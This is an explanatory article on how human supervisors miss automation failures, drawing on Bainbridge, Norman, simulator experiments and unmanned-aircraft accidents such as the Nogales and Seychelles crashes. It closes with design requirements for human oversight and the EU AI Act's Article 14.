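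Misses by the automation and the crew can become linked in several ways:

- They rely on the same sensor, as Perseus-A's autopilot and attitude display did.
- The automation compensates for a fault, which keeps the usual signs of it from appearing.
- The crew gets out of practice at the work that the automation normally does.
- The fault becomes visible so late that the crew has too little time to understand it.

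Some faults are also hard for both people and computers to recognise, so the two would tend to miss the same faults even if automation had no effect on the crew.

### Compensating until it cannot

In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power. The imbalance would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot corrected for it until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The 747 rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged.

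The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) used this accident in *The "Problem" of Automation* to argue that the problem was poor feedback, because the autopilot had been having difficulty for some time and nothing drew the crew's attention to it. Critics of automation had instead said that there was too much of it.

An autopilot that compensates for a failure can also hide it from the crew. In a hypothetical aircraft, the autopilot can turn the control wheel by up to 20 degrees, and a failing engine requires one more degree of correction every minute. For 20 minutes the aircraft flies straight and the heading display shows no change, and then the aircraft starts to roll. An alert set to go off at 10 degrees of wheel would have warned the crew ten minutes before the roll.

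The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described the same effect in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. She advised having the automation monitor unusual movements as well as correct them, and designing automatic systems to fail obviously.

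Norman made his case with two thought experiments. In one, a captain hands the aircraft over to an autopilot, and in the other, to a first officer who flies by hand. In both cases the captain no longer makes the corrections and so is "out of the loop". But a first officer who had to keep increasing the correction would probably mention it, and the captain would start looking for the reason.

Surprisingly, Norman concluded from this that the automation of the 1980s was not powerful enough. It could take over a pilot's routine work, but it could not handle every abnormal situation or comment on its own difficulties as a colleague would. He thought designers should make it either more intelligent or less intelligent.

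The talkative first officer is an idealised comparison, as one of Norman's own cases shows. In 1979 a commuter aircraft hit the ground while approaching an airport on Cape Cod. The first officer had called out that the approach was too low but got no reply. The captain, who was also the airline's president, rarely replied, so the first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated and possibly already dead. In an earlier United Airlines test, captains secretly pretended to be incapacitated during simulated approaches. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

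Norman included the Cape Cod crash to show that people can lose track of a flight even without automation. The crash also shows that a human at the controls does not guarantee good feedback.

Another of his cases raises a problem for designers who would simply display more information. In a 1987 report, a three-engine airliner at 35,000 feet was leaking fuel from one wing and had become unbalanced. The crew had not noticed that the autopilot was holding the control wheel to the right. The second officer's remark about an odd fuel reading eventually led the captain to notice the wheel. By then the fuel was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

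The wheel had been turning in front of the pilots the whole time. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, and the second officer again missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the report of the original incident. One informal trial is weak evidence that people can overlook a slow change in plain view, even when they have reason to know about it. Operators of a Shadow or a Global Hawk lacked even this cue, because their ground control stations had no control wheel for the autopilot to move.

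Norman accepted that he could not say how to provide good feedback in general. A programmer could easily write a warning for a control wheel that kept turning, but the next fault would involve a different system and different signs. A separate alarm for every instrument would overwhelm the crew. He suggested, plausibly, that designers had neglected the problem because an autopilot works well without reporting what it is doing, so they could meet their specification and consider the job finished.

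### The work left over

Feedback would help a crew notice a fault, but they would still have to know how to respond. Bainbridge doubted that people who mostly watched a machine would keep that skill.

Her argument starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tend to be an arbitrary collection that includes the rare and difficult cases, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting them. The operator's two main jobs are to check that the automation is working and to take over when it is not.

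Bainbridge thought the checking was close to impossible. Vigilance experiments going back to the 1940s and 1950s had found that even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write the readings down does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

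Operators also cannot check each decision as a computer makes it, because companies install computers to make certain decisions faster or more accurately than a person can. At best, operators can judge whether the results look acceptable. The Watchkeeper crew who crashed in fog were in this position, and their last approach looked normal.

People monitor a system even less carefully when it has nearly always worked over a long period, a tendency researchers call complacency. In a later essay about automated cars, Norman wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because a supervisor may see it work for hundreds or thousands of hours before it fails.

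However, complacency and boredom cannot account for all the missed warnings in unmanned aircraft accidents. They may explain missed warnings on a quiet night shift in a power station, but the crew of Perseus-A was conducting a flight test and had too much to do.

Taking over requires skill, and Bainbridge explained how that skill fades. An experienced plant operator changes a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions. A beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly, so the process swings around its target. The sense of how much to adjust and when deteriorates more than any other part of the skill without practice. An expert who has spent months watching an automatic system may therefore control the process like a beginner after taking over. If the process then starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is the original fault or their own clumsy control.

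Knowledge also fades without frequent use, and people learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge expected people to retain little from classroom lessons without practical exercises, a concern for programmes like DASH that taught emergencies by lecture. She also warned that the supervisors of her day relied on skills they had gained by doing the work by hand, which their successors would lack.

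Perhaps the final irony, she wrote, is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene and so get the least practice from ordinary work.

Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment of her own and draws largely on process plants such as chemical works, where operators often had several minutes to think about a fault before acting. Her account of fading manual skill applies better to Predator pilots, who had a control stick, than to Global Hawk crews, who never flew the aircraft by hand. But Global Hawk crews could still lose the ability to diagnose faults, which she treated as a separate skill.

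### Finding out too late

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) combines simulator studies of airliner crews with surveys and incident reports. It describes pilots who had plenty of recent practice and still lost track of what their aircraft was doing. Pilots expressed their confusion in questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

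An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something other than what the crew expects. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the automation acted without an immediately preceding command, the crew had gaps in their understanding of how it worked, and the displays showed little about what it was doing or would do next.

Crews usually discovered their mistake from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when it flew past the point where it should have started descending or climbed through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they had lost some of the time they had to correct it. At high altitude that may not matter, but just above a runway even the Predator's seven-second disconnect could be too slow.

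Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, a use of time that designers tend to forget. Someone who takes over from automation in an emergency has to act without that preparation. She concluded that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant.

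Woods and Sarter added that as a situation gets worse, a crew has to monitor more, talk more and work out more. An awkward menu that wastes a few seconds on a calm flight then becomes a much bigger burden. Small errors can build on one another until the crew has turned a minor problem into a disaster. Reviewers who know how it ended wonder why nobody put the evidence together.

But they also found that most of these misunderstandings ended harmlessly. Crews knew which features to avoid, warned each other, and usually recovered in time. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that engineers treat the variability of human behaviour as a liability to be controlled, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. Accident records are a poor guide here because they leave out the flights on which people compensated successfully.

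### What happened when experimenters made the automation fail?

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem by giving people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and then making the program fail. People with poorer awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. Awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept beforehand. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason for poorer awareness was that people had gone from actively working through the problem to passively receiving an answer.

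*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (Hancock, 2014) found a similar advantage for staying involved. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulator in which they had to track a course, monitor instruments and attack targets. A computer helped only with the targeting, doing either all or part of it. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when the computer did only part of the targeting. This suggests that they did not give monitoring the attention that full automation should have freed, though the sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

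The most relevant experiment for unmanned aircraft tested warnings instead of an autopilot. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated unmanned aircraft to a series of targets. They also had to search the ground for camouflaged objects and watch gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred, each lasting 30 seconds.

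One group of pilots had to find the failures unaided, and another had an audible alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were 60 percent reliable. One alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew whether their alert was perfect and, if not, which kind of mistake to expect.

| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
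|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures caught, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time spent looking at the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

When the pilots were busy, those with an unreliable alert did far worse than those with no alert. Recordings of their eye movements help explain why. Pilots who expected false alarms took about 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with a perfectly reliable alert. The pilots who expected false alarms then spent several more seconds making sure that the failure was real.

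Pilots whose alert tended to miss failures looked at the gauges promptly when it sounded. When it was silent, they checked the gauges more often than even pilots with no alert did. Despite this extra checking, they caught only 58 percent of failures under high workload. They also appeared to find fewer of the camouflaged objects, although that difference could have been due to chance.

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports consistent results from two smaller experiments that used similar simulations, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants handled system failures less well when the automation gave false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when it missed failures. A designer who makes an alert more sensitive therefore reduces the harm from misses but increases the harm from false alarms.

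In these experiments, pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms missed real failures partly because they trusted it too little, which complicates the idea that people fail because they trust automation too much. But failures came far more often than they would in service, and the alerts were less than roughly 70 percent reliable, the level below which such an aid is not worth having, by an estimate that Wickens and colleagues cite. The table also combines failures that set off the alert with failures that did not, so it does not show how often people miss the faults that the automation has missed, which the loss calculation depends on.

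### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

Individual experiments are small, so researchers have tried combining them. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation ("DOA"). They were looking for a "lumberjack effect", which they named after felled trees because taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails.

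The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did and by how well people performed, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. This statistic is +1 if performance improved with every increase in automation, −1 if it declined with every increase, and 0 if there was no trend. It averaged +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed.

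Both averages fit the prediction, but the second comes from only nine experiments. In five of them, people coped worse after more automation, while three showed practically no trend and one showed the opposite. Awareness also declined on average, with a tau of −0.29. Five experiments found a decline, four found no trend and two found an improvement. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, in which Endsley and David Kaber (1999) had 30 people control a simulation with several automation failures.

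Performance seemed to drop much more steeply after a failure when the automation chose what to do as well as analysing information. In six experiments that compared the two kinds of automation, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure, but only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 needs confirmation. If confirmed, it would support designs in which a computer diagnoses a fault and a person chooses the response.

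#### The test in a nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning found only four experiments with other participants, and their results were inconsistent. More automation improved routine performance in one, made no difference in two and made it worse in the fourth, which simulated routing unmanned aircraft. Only one of the four tested what happened after a failure, and it found no effect.

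They also doubted that anyone could place real automation on a single scale from less to more. Several airlines had defined levels of automation for their pilots and later dropped them, because pilots switch autopilot features on and off in many combinations. A Predator with airspeed hold on and heading hold off is just as hard to place on such a scale.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the prediction on expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. A computer helped the crews run test procedures on a pressure relief system, at one of several degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than crews with less. They also scored higher on the experimenters' measure of situation awareness.

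In their reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment did not test how people cope when automation fails, because the valve broke but the computer aid kept working. Eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference, and the experimenters had not measured routine performance. To score awareness, the experimenters asked operators which plant measurements were important, not what their current values were. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

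The objection about the valve is strong, because a crew with a working aid is in a different position from a crew whose autopilot is following a false reading. But the experiment still counts against the broad claim that more automation always makes people less able to deal with trouble. It also fits Norman's view quite well. The effect of automation may depend more on what it hides than on how much of the work it does. An aid that leads a crew through a procedure does not conceal a stuck valve, whereas the 747's autopilot did conceal a weak engine.

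Newer work has not settled the question. Vasta and Biondi (2025) carried out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed about whether drivers of partly automated cars looked away from the road much more often. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a facility for comparing degrees of automation, as the economics of new reactors favour using more of it. A convincing test would give professional operators both routine work and rare failures of the automation itself, and would record separately how many of those failures they caught.

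## Did better control stations and training help?

Some designers and managers gave crews clearer controls and warnings, or prepared them more thoroughly for emergencies, to help them catch what the automation missed.

### A full cockpit for a small aircraft

The X-36, a jet-powered model of a tailless fighter, flew in 1997 with one of the most carefully designed ground control stations of its time. The aircraft was about 18 feet long, just over a quarter of full size. Its designers kept a pilot in control throughout the flight because, according to Merlin, they wanted to avoid the cost and complexity of an autonomous control system, which might also have reacted badly to unforeseen events.

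Boeing's project pilot, Laurence Walker, argued for a full-size cockpit on the ground because a remote pilot starts with fewer cues than a pilot on board. He thought designers of small aircraft should resist the temptation to shrink the controls and displays too.

The station had a full-size stick, rudder pedals and throttle, and two 20-inch monitors. One showed the view from a camera on the aircraft with a head-up display laid over it. The other showed a map, engine and fuel data, and warnings. An alarm drew attention to each new warning. A spare could replace either monitor.

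A microphone in the aircraft sent back the sound of the engine. More than once, the team heard a screech at high power or an engine stall before the problem became serious.

The team also worked to keep the pilot's eyes on the head-up display, the only source of information about the aircraft's pitch and bank. The X-36 rolled very quickly and gusts easily upset it, so a pilot who looked down to shuffle test cards on a kneeboard could miss a dangerous movement. The team built a tray for the cards at the bottom edge of the monitor. They put the pilot under a tent-like cover, open at the back so an engineer could help, and gave the engineers discussing test results a separate voice channel.

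On the second flight, the X-36 was about 10 miles away at 12,000 feet when its signals weakened. The display froze and showed a large X, meaning the aircraft had lost its link and was flying by itself. The pilot regained the link several times and lost it again within seconds. Each time, the display showed the aircraft banking more steeply, at angles well beyond any the team had yet flown. The pilot eventually regained control and landed normally.

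The cockpit could not prevent the radio failure, but the X showed the pilot at once that the picture was out of date. The Predator B crew at Nogales had no such warning. The NTSB found that their station did not display a message when a console locked up or show how much of the system had stopped working. A pilot had to infer the fault from readings that had stopped changing.

Walker was glad the team had made the extra effort, and the engine sounds are good evidence that at least one feature helped. But nobody flew the X-36 from a simpler station for comparison. The team also included a test pilot and specialist engineers, and the flights were short and closely watched. Any of these may have prevented an accident.

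Another team at the same NASA centre succeeded with a very different station. AeroVironment, whose staff had long experience with radio-controlled models, flew its solar-powered Helios with a hobbyist's type of stick. The aircraft's camera pointed along the wing to monitor the structure and motors and gave no forward view. In both day and night flights, one crew handled takeoff and landing by sight, and another flew the rest from a ground control station. Flying a slow solar aircraft made different demands on a crew than flying a small jet, so the X-36's success does not mean every unmanned aircraft needed a fighter cockpit.

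### What became of the Nogales recommendations?

In October 2007, the NTSB asked US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, add clear warnings for serious faults, ranked by urgency, and find out why its consoles kept locking up. CBP had already reviewed its programme and developed new policies, procedures and training. The board was encouraged by this work and requested a reply to its recommendations within 90 days.

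Another console lockup occurred on 17 November 2006, seven months after the Nogales crash, during an experimental flight of a new Predator B. The pilot commanded the aircraft to return, but a camera fault changed the view during the landing, and the pilot steered off the side of the runway. The aircraft had only minor damage.

Concannon and Worrells report in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* that by 2012 the manufacturer, General Atomics, had changed its hardware and software to prevent accidental shutdowns. They do not describe the changes, so it is unclear whether these included the interlock that would prevent operators from switching consoles until the levers matched.

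That spring they surveyed crew members who flew General Atomics aircraft in US airspace. They received 39 usable responses from a population of fewer than 100:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft has measures to prevent accidental engine shutdown | 87% | 8% |
| The engine can restart without a link to the ground | 82% | 8% |
| Emergency training ensures that crews are proficient | 77% | 13% |
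| Visual warnings of critical faults are adequate | 72% | 15% |
| The organisation has taken adequate steps to correct lockups | 72% | 10% |
| A backup pilot must be readily available | 67% | 8% |
| Audible warnings of critical faults are adequate | 62% | 21% |
| The controls reflect modern human factors engineering | 33% | 54% |
| The station's layout reflects modern human factors engineering | 26% | 56% |

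The remaining respondents were undecided. The answers suggest that CBP and General Atomics had dealt with the specific cause of the Nogales crash more successfully than with the inadequate warnings. The NTSB had asked for clearer warnings more than four years earlier, which should have been enough time to provide them, but a fifth of the crew members still thought the audible ones were inadequate. The survey did not ask whether each fault had its own sound or whether the station ranked warnings by urgency.

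Concannon and six of the respondents worked for General Atomics, so the favourable answers warrant some caution. The criticism of the controls and layout is more persuasive because it went against the company's interest. But all the answers are opinions, and a crew member could believe that a safeguard worked without ever having needed it.

### Pulling the wrong lever

On 4 April 2012, while the survey was under way, an MQ-9 pilot accidentally cut off the engine's fuel soon after taking off from the Seychelles. The accident involved the condition lever, which also stopped the engine at Nogales, and the lever for the flaps, movable wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed.

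The pilot turned on airspeed hold before raising the flaps, which was the wrong order. A "Flaps Override" warning appeared, and the sensor operator, who ran the aircraft's camera, read it aloud. The pilot acknowledged the warning and three seconds later pulled the condition lever back instead of moving the flap lever. The engine stopped at about 1,800 feet.

The warnings worked better than at Nogales, since the sensor operator reported the engine failure eight seconds after the fuel valve closed. But the message "Engine Out Detected" described only the engine failure. A message that the condition lever was at "Stop" would have pointed to the mistake.

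The emergency checklist also did not help the pilot discover that the condition lever was already too far back. Its third step was to move the lever back as required. That made sense after a mechanical failure, because the furthest position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind and helped the aircraft glide.

The crew turned towards the runway, and a second pilot in the station suggested lowering the landing gear. This took two actions, moving a handle and then pulling a trigger on the stick. The pilot moved the handle and said the gear was coming down, but never pulled the trigger. The message "Ready To Lower Landing Gear" stayed on the head-up display for the rest of the flight.

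The crew didn't notice that the landing gear was still up. The sensor operator should have checked it with the camera, but kept the camera on the runway to help with the approach. The second pilot had seen the handle move and was watching the aircraft's height, speed and distance. The MQ-9 hit the runway on its belly, skidded, rose into the air again and crashed into the sea 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the engine had stopped. Simulations suggested that it could have landed with little or no damage if the gear had been down.

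The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* blamed the pilot for moving the wrong lever and the crew for failing to lower and check the landing gear. It also said the pilot's limited recent launch experience contributed substantially. The pilot had more than 900 hours on the MQ-9 but had flown only one launch in the previous 60 days. The board did not list the lever layout as a cause or contributing factor.

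The same kind of slip destroyed another MQ-9 at Syracuse, New York, on 25 June 2020. Its pilot pulled the condition lever instead of moving the flap lever, and the aircraft hit the ground 21 seconds after losing power. This time Air Force investigators named the console's layout as a substantial contributing factor.

The pilot at Nogales failed to move a lever before changing consoles, while the pilots in the Seychelles and at Syracuse moved one they should have left alone.

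The two errors therefore need different safeguards. An interlock that compares two consoles during a handover could have prevented the Nogales shutdown, but it would not stop a pilot from pulling the wrong lever on a single console. To prevent that mistake, designers could move the levers farther apart, give their handles different shapes, or put a guard on the one that stops the engine. Software could also require a second action before closing the fuel valve in flight. This action would have to be quick, because a crew might need to cut off fuel during a fire.

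Prevention mattered even more at Syracuse because the crew had little time to recover. If they had needed eight seconds to notice the engine failure, as in the Seychelles, they would have had 13 seconds left to find the mistake and act. Better emergency training might help a crew use those 13 seconds, but it would be a weak substitute for a lever that was hard to pull by accident.

### Did accident rates improve?

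The MQ-9's accident rate fell sharply in its early years and then levelled off. The Air Force rates that Jaussi and Hoffmann published in 2018 cover everything from the first flight onwards, which makes later changes hard to see. Subtracting the earlier mishaps from each total gives a separate rate for each period:

| Flight hours | Class A mishaps, approximately | Rate per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
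| First 100,000 | 12 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 to 506,000 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 506,000 to 1.14 million | 19 | 3.0 |

A rate of 4.1 per 100,000 hours over the first 506,000 hours implies about 21 mishaps, 12 of them in the first 100,000 hours and 9 in the next 406,000. The early drop was too large to be a rounding error, though more reliable parts, more experienced crews and better controls could all have contributed to it. The small rise in the last period could easily be due to chance, but the rate shows no sign of continued improvement.

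The Army's accident figures are less encouraging. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, written by an Army safety officer, covers accidents up to fiscal year 2021 (Koch, 2021). Over five years, human error accounted for an average of 41 percent of accidents involving the Gray Eagle, a larger relative of the Predator. For the Shadow, the share rose from 17 percent to 40 percent between one three-year period and the next. Equipment failure was still the most common cause of Army unmanned aircraft accidents overall.

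A larger share of human error can simply mean that equipment has improved, as it largely did for the Predator between 1997 and 2006. That does not seem to explain the Shadow's figures, because its overall rate for Class B and C mishaps, which are less severe than Class A, nearly doubled. If the rate exactly doubled while the share due to human error rose from 17 to 40 percent, then:

change in human-error rate = 2 × 0.40 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 4.7

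Accidents from human error would have become almost five times as common per flight hour, and those from other causes about 1.4 times as common. These estimates are rough because Koch's figures for the rate and the shares do not cover exactly the same years.

Crews may have been getting less practice. The Shadow fleet flew 77,286 hours in fiscal 2017 but about 30,700 in fiscal 2021, a drop of 60 percent. If the number of crews did not fall as quickly, the average crew would have flown less. That would fit with the Seychelles accident and Bainbridge's argument about fading skill, but the Army's totals do not show how often individual operators flew.

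Koch recommended strict use of checklists, better training and closer supervision. His examples suggest that software could have caught some of the same mistakes. In one case, a crew did not load terrain data into the control station, and the aircraft flew into the ground. In another, a crew launched an aircraft in the wrong flight mode, and it pitched down immediately. A computer could check for terrain data and the right mode before allowing a launch, much as an interlock could check the levers on a Predator B.

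The Army's method of classifying accidents may make design solutions easier to overlook. It divides human error into failures of leaders, support, training, standards and individuals. Investigators might put a confusing control under "support", but no category is specifically for design. A supervisor who reads that an individual failed to follow a standard will naturally think first of enforcing the standard.

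### Redesign, training or crew procedures?

A redesign can reduce one kind of mistake and still create another. Predator pilots once needed about seven seconds and four menus to turn off the autopilot. By 2010 they could do it with a switch, a clear improvement if they had to take over close to the ground. But the switch was named "Landing Configuration Switch", which Merlin calls badly misleading. The pilot whose Predator crashed near Kandahar that December meant to press it but instead pressed the stability augmentation switch on the control stick.

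The MQ-9 had a similar button on its stick. The pilot in the Seychelles used it to turn off every hold mode 15 seconds after the engine stopped, and nothing in the accident suggests that disconnecting the autopilot was difficult. The Kandahar mistake is therefore a reason for a clearer name and a more distinctive switch, but a poor reason to go back to the menus.

Better displays also have limits, because the pilot has to look at them at the right moment. On 31 August 2010 an MQ-9 pilot in California was practising slow flight with a stall speed of 69 knots shown on the head-up display. The aircraft slowed to as little as 61 knots and spent eight seconds below its stall speed before it spun and crashed. Investigators found that the pilot had been concentrating on the angle of the wing to the air. A stick that shakes near the stall would have warned the pilot wherever the pilot was looking.

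The investigators also criticised General Atomics' training programme for not preparing the pilot for the risks of such slow flight. Training was probably the better remedy for that part of the accident, because warnings cannot cover every judgement about how to fly a manoeuvre, and a pilot who understands the danger knows which reading to watch.

Training needs to cover routine tasks such as launches. Crews in the Seychelles met weekly for emergency training on the ground during a 33-day break from flying, although the pilot was on leave for part of that time. On the day of the accident, the sensor operator thought the pilot seemed "rusty". Air Force investigators later reproduced the accident in a simulator with an experienced launch crew. Regular simulator sessions could let pilots practice launches, including the dull steps where they might reach for the wrong lever, while their aircraft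 are out of service.

A second pilot is useful but does not guarantee an independent check. At Nogales, an instructor who arrived late quickly saw that the levers were in the wrong positions. In the Seychelles, another pilot was already in the station and correctly suggested lowering the gear, but then accepted the reply that it was coming down. The MQ-9's manual already required a stronger check, in which the sensor operator confirmed the position of the gear on the aircraft. The crew skipped it when they were busiest, as crews often do, so an insistent warning when the aircraft was close to the ground with its gear up would have been a valuable addition.

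Some improvements cost very little. Mark Pestana, who flew an MQ-9 for NASA, complained that people walked in and out of ground control stations, phones rang, and others chatted during landings. A supervisor could limit visitors and conversation during takeoff and landing without changing any equipment. The X-36 team had solved the same problem with a tent and a separate voice channel.

A better console or better training probably would not have saved the Syracuse wing's MQ-9 Reaper that crashed into Lake Ontario on 12 November 2013. Its satellite positioning and inertial navigation systems failed, and false attitude data reached the autopilot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash*, the aircraft became uncontrollable because it could not determine its attitude. The crew had started the appropriate emergency checklist. As with Perseus-A, the most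 promising solution was an aircraft that could detect bad attitude data and fly without it.

For a predictable slip, such as pulling the wrong lever, redesign should come first because it works no matter how well the pilot is performing that day. Training is more useful for unfamiliar problems that the pilot has to diagnose. Crew procedures can provide inexpensive protection while engineers work on a permanent fix, but the Nogales and Seychelles crews both skipped a step that would have helped.

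### Why did redesign take so long?

The Air Force began using the Predator while its manufacturer was still developing it. The aircraft flew its first combat missions in 1995, and demand for surveillance led the Pentagon to skip the testing and evaluation that a new crewed aircraft would normally have received. Concannon and Worrells write that the programme had no human factors engineers at the start, and that its control stations resembled computers more than cockpits. They argue that wartime demand created a "make do" culture that later contributed to the Nogales crash.

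The NTSB noted that CBP had been told to start flying the Predator B within a very short time and depended heavily on its contractors. CBP had not required General Atomics to carry out a full safety assessment. In such an assessment, the company might have examined what would happen if a pilot changed consoles without moving the condition lever. That mistake had already caused a Coast Guard engine shutdown in 2004.

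Removing the crew saved money partly because less testing was needed. Merlin writes that unmanned research aircraft could do without backup systems and the tests needed to approve an aircraft for carrying people. These savings made sense for an aircraft that might make a few flights over an empty range, but they were harder to justify once aircraft designed the same way were flying every day.

An invented calculation shows how cheap aircraft weaken the financial case for redesign. Suppose that a new console costs $20 million to develop, test and install across a fleet, and prevents one crash every eight years:

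| Cost of each aircraft | Average saving per year | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $1.1 million | About 18 years |
| $90 million | $11.3 million | Under 2 years |

For a crewed aircraft, the redesign might also save a pilot's life. Because an unmanned aircraft is cheaper and has no pilot aboard, a manager could reasonably decide to spend the money elsewhere, although this reasoning ignores the danger to people on the ground.

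Other users also inherited early decisions about the Predator's controls. NASA's MQ-9 had a station based on the military one, and its pilots had to navigate more than 60 pages of data. Once several organisations had bought similar stations and trained people on them, changing the layout meant replacing equipment and teaching experienced crews new habits. Pilots switching between old and new stations might make more mistakes for a while.

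But neither cost nor disruption explains well why the condition lever remained easy to confuse with the flap lever for eight years. A guard or a differently shaped handle would have been much cheaper than a new console. The Seychelles investigation had traced the error to the pilot's lack of recent practice, which gave the Air Force a reason to schedule more launches but little reason to change the lever.

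## What do these accidents suggest for human oversight of automated systems?

Investigators can learn more from an accident by asking what the crew's equipment and training lacked, as well as what the crew did wrong. Asking that about the unmanned aircraft accidents produces seven requirements for any system that relies on a human supervisor:

| Requirement | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Show the automation's mode and what it will do next | A Hunter crew took over an aircraft without knowing its autopilot was off |
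| Check sensor data before acting on it | A Fire Scout at 498 feet shut down its engine because of a false height reading |
| Give the supervisor information that does not come from the automation | A DASH controller's altitude readout only repeated his own command |
| Allow enough time to take over | An MQ-9 hit the ground at Syracuse 21 seconds after losing power |
| Make the safe action easy and the dangerous one hard | The pilot at Nogales cut off the fuel just by changing consoles |
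| Confirm that commands took effect | The officer trying to stop Theseus had no sign that his first command had failed |
| Rehearse failures | The Perseus-A team had emergency procedures only for takeoff |

The table does not rank the requirements because accidents can show that a missing feature mattered, but not how many flights went well without it. Some requirements also conflict, since a control that is quick to use in an emergency can also be easy to use by accident, as on Theseus.

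### When is an oversight role workable?

A manager can turn the requirements into a short test. For each way the automation might fail, the questions are:

1. Would the supervisor notice, using information that does not depend on the automation?
2. Could they diagnose the problem and correct it before the harm became irreversible?
3. Could they tell whether the correction had worked?
4. Has anyone measured how often supervisors succeed when the automation misses this failure?

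The second question compares two lengths of time. The role is workable only if:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to take control + time for the correction to work < time until the harm is irreversible

The Syracuse crew had 21 seconds for all four steps, while the Watchkeeper crew who crashed in fog had almost a minute. More time would not have helped the Watchkeeper crew much, but a plain message about the false touchdown might have.

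If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, even a diligent person will probably miss that failure. If the answer to the fourth is no, nobody knows whether the person would catch it, even if they score well on faults in general.

### What does the law require?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the rule, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do this must be able to:

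- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves abnormally;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- stop it in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some policing, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who accepts the first one's word, as in the Seychelles accident, adds no real check.

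The rule covers several of the seven requirements, but not the time a person needs to take over, confirmation that a command worked, or practice with failures. A regulator could reasonably interpret the word "effectively" to include all three. Stopping in a safe state may be harder than it sounds, because a stop command can itself cause a crash, as it did for one Watchkeeper.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the article requires providers to enable people to be aware of this bias. They also describe responsibility as unevenly divided between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Awareness alone seems a weak remedy, as it was for the second officer in Norman's simulator re-enactment.

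These rules do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed even if technical standards are late. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those for public authorities have separate terms.

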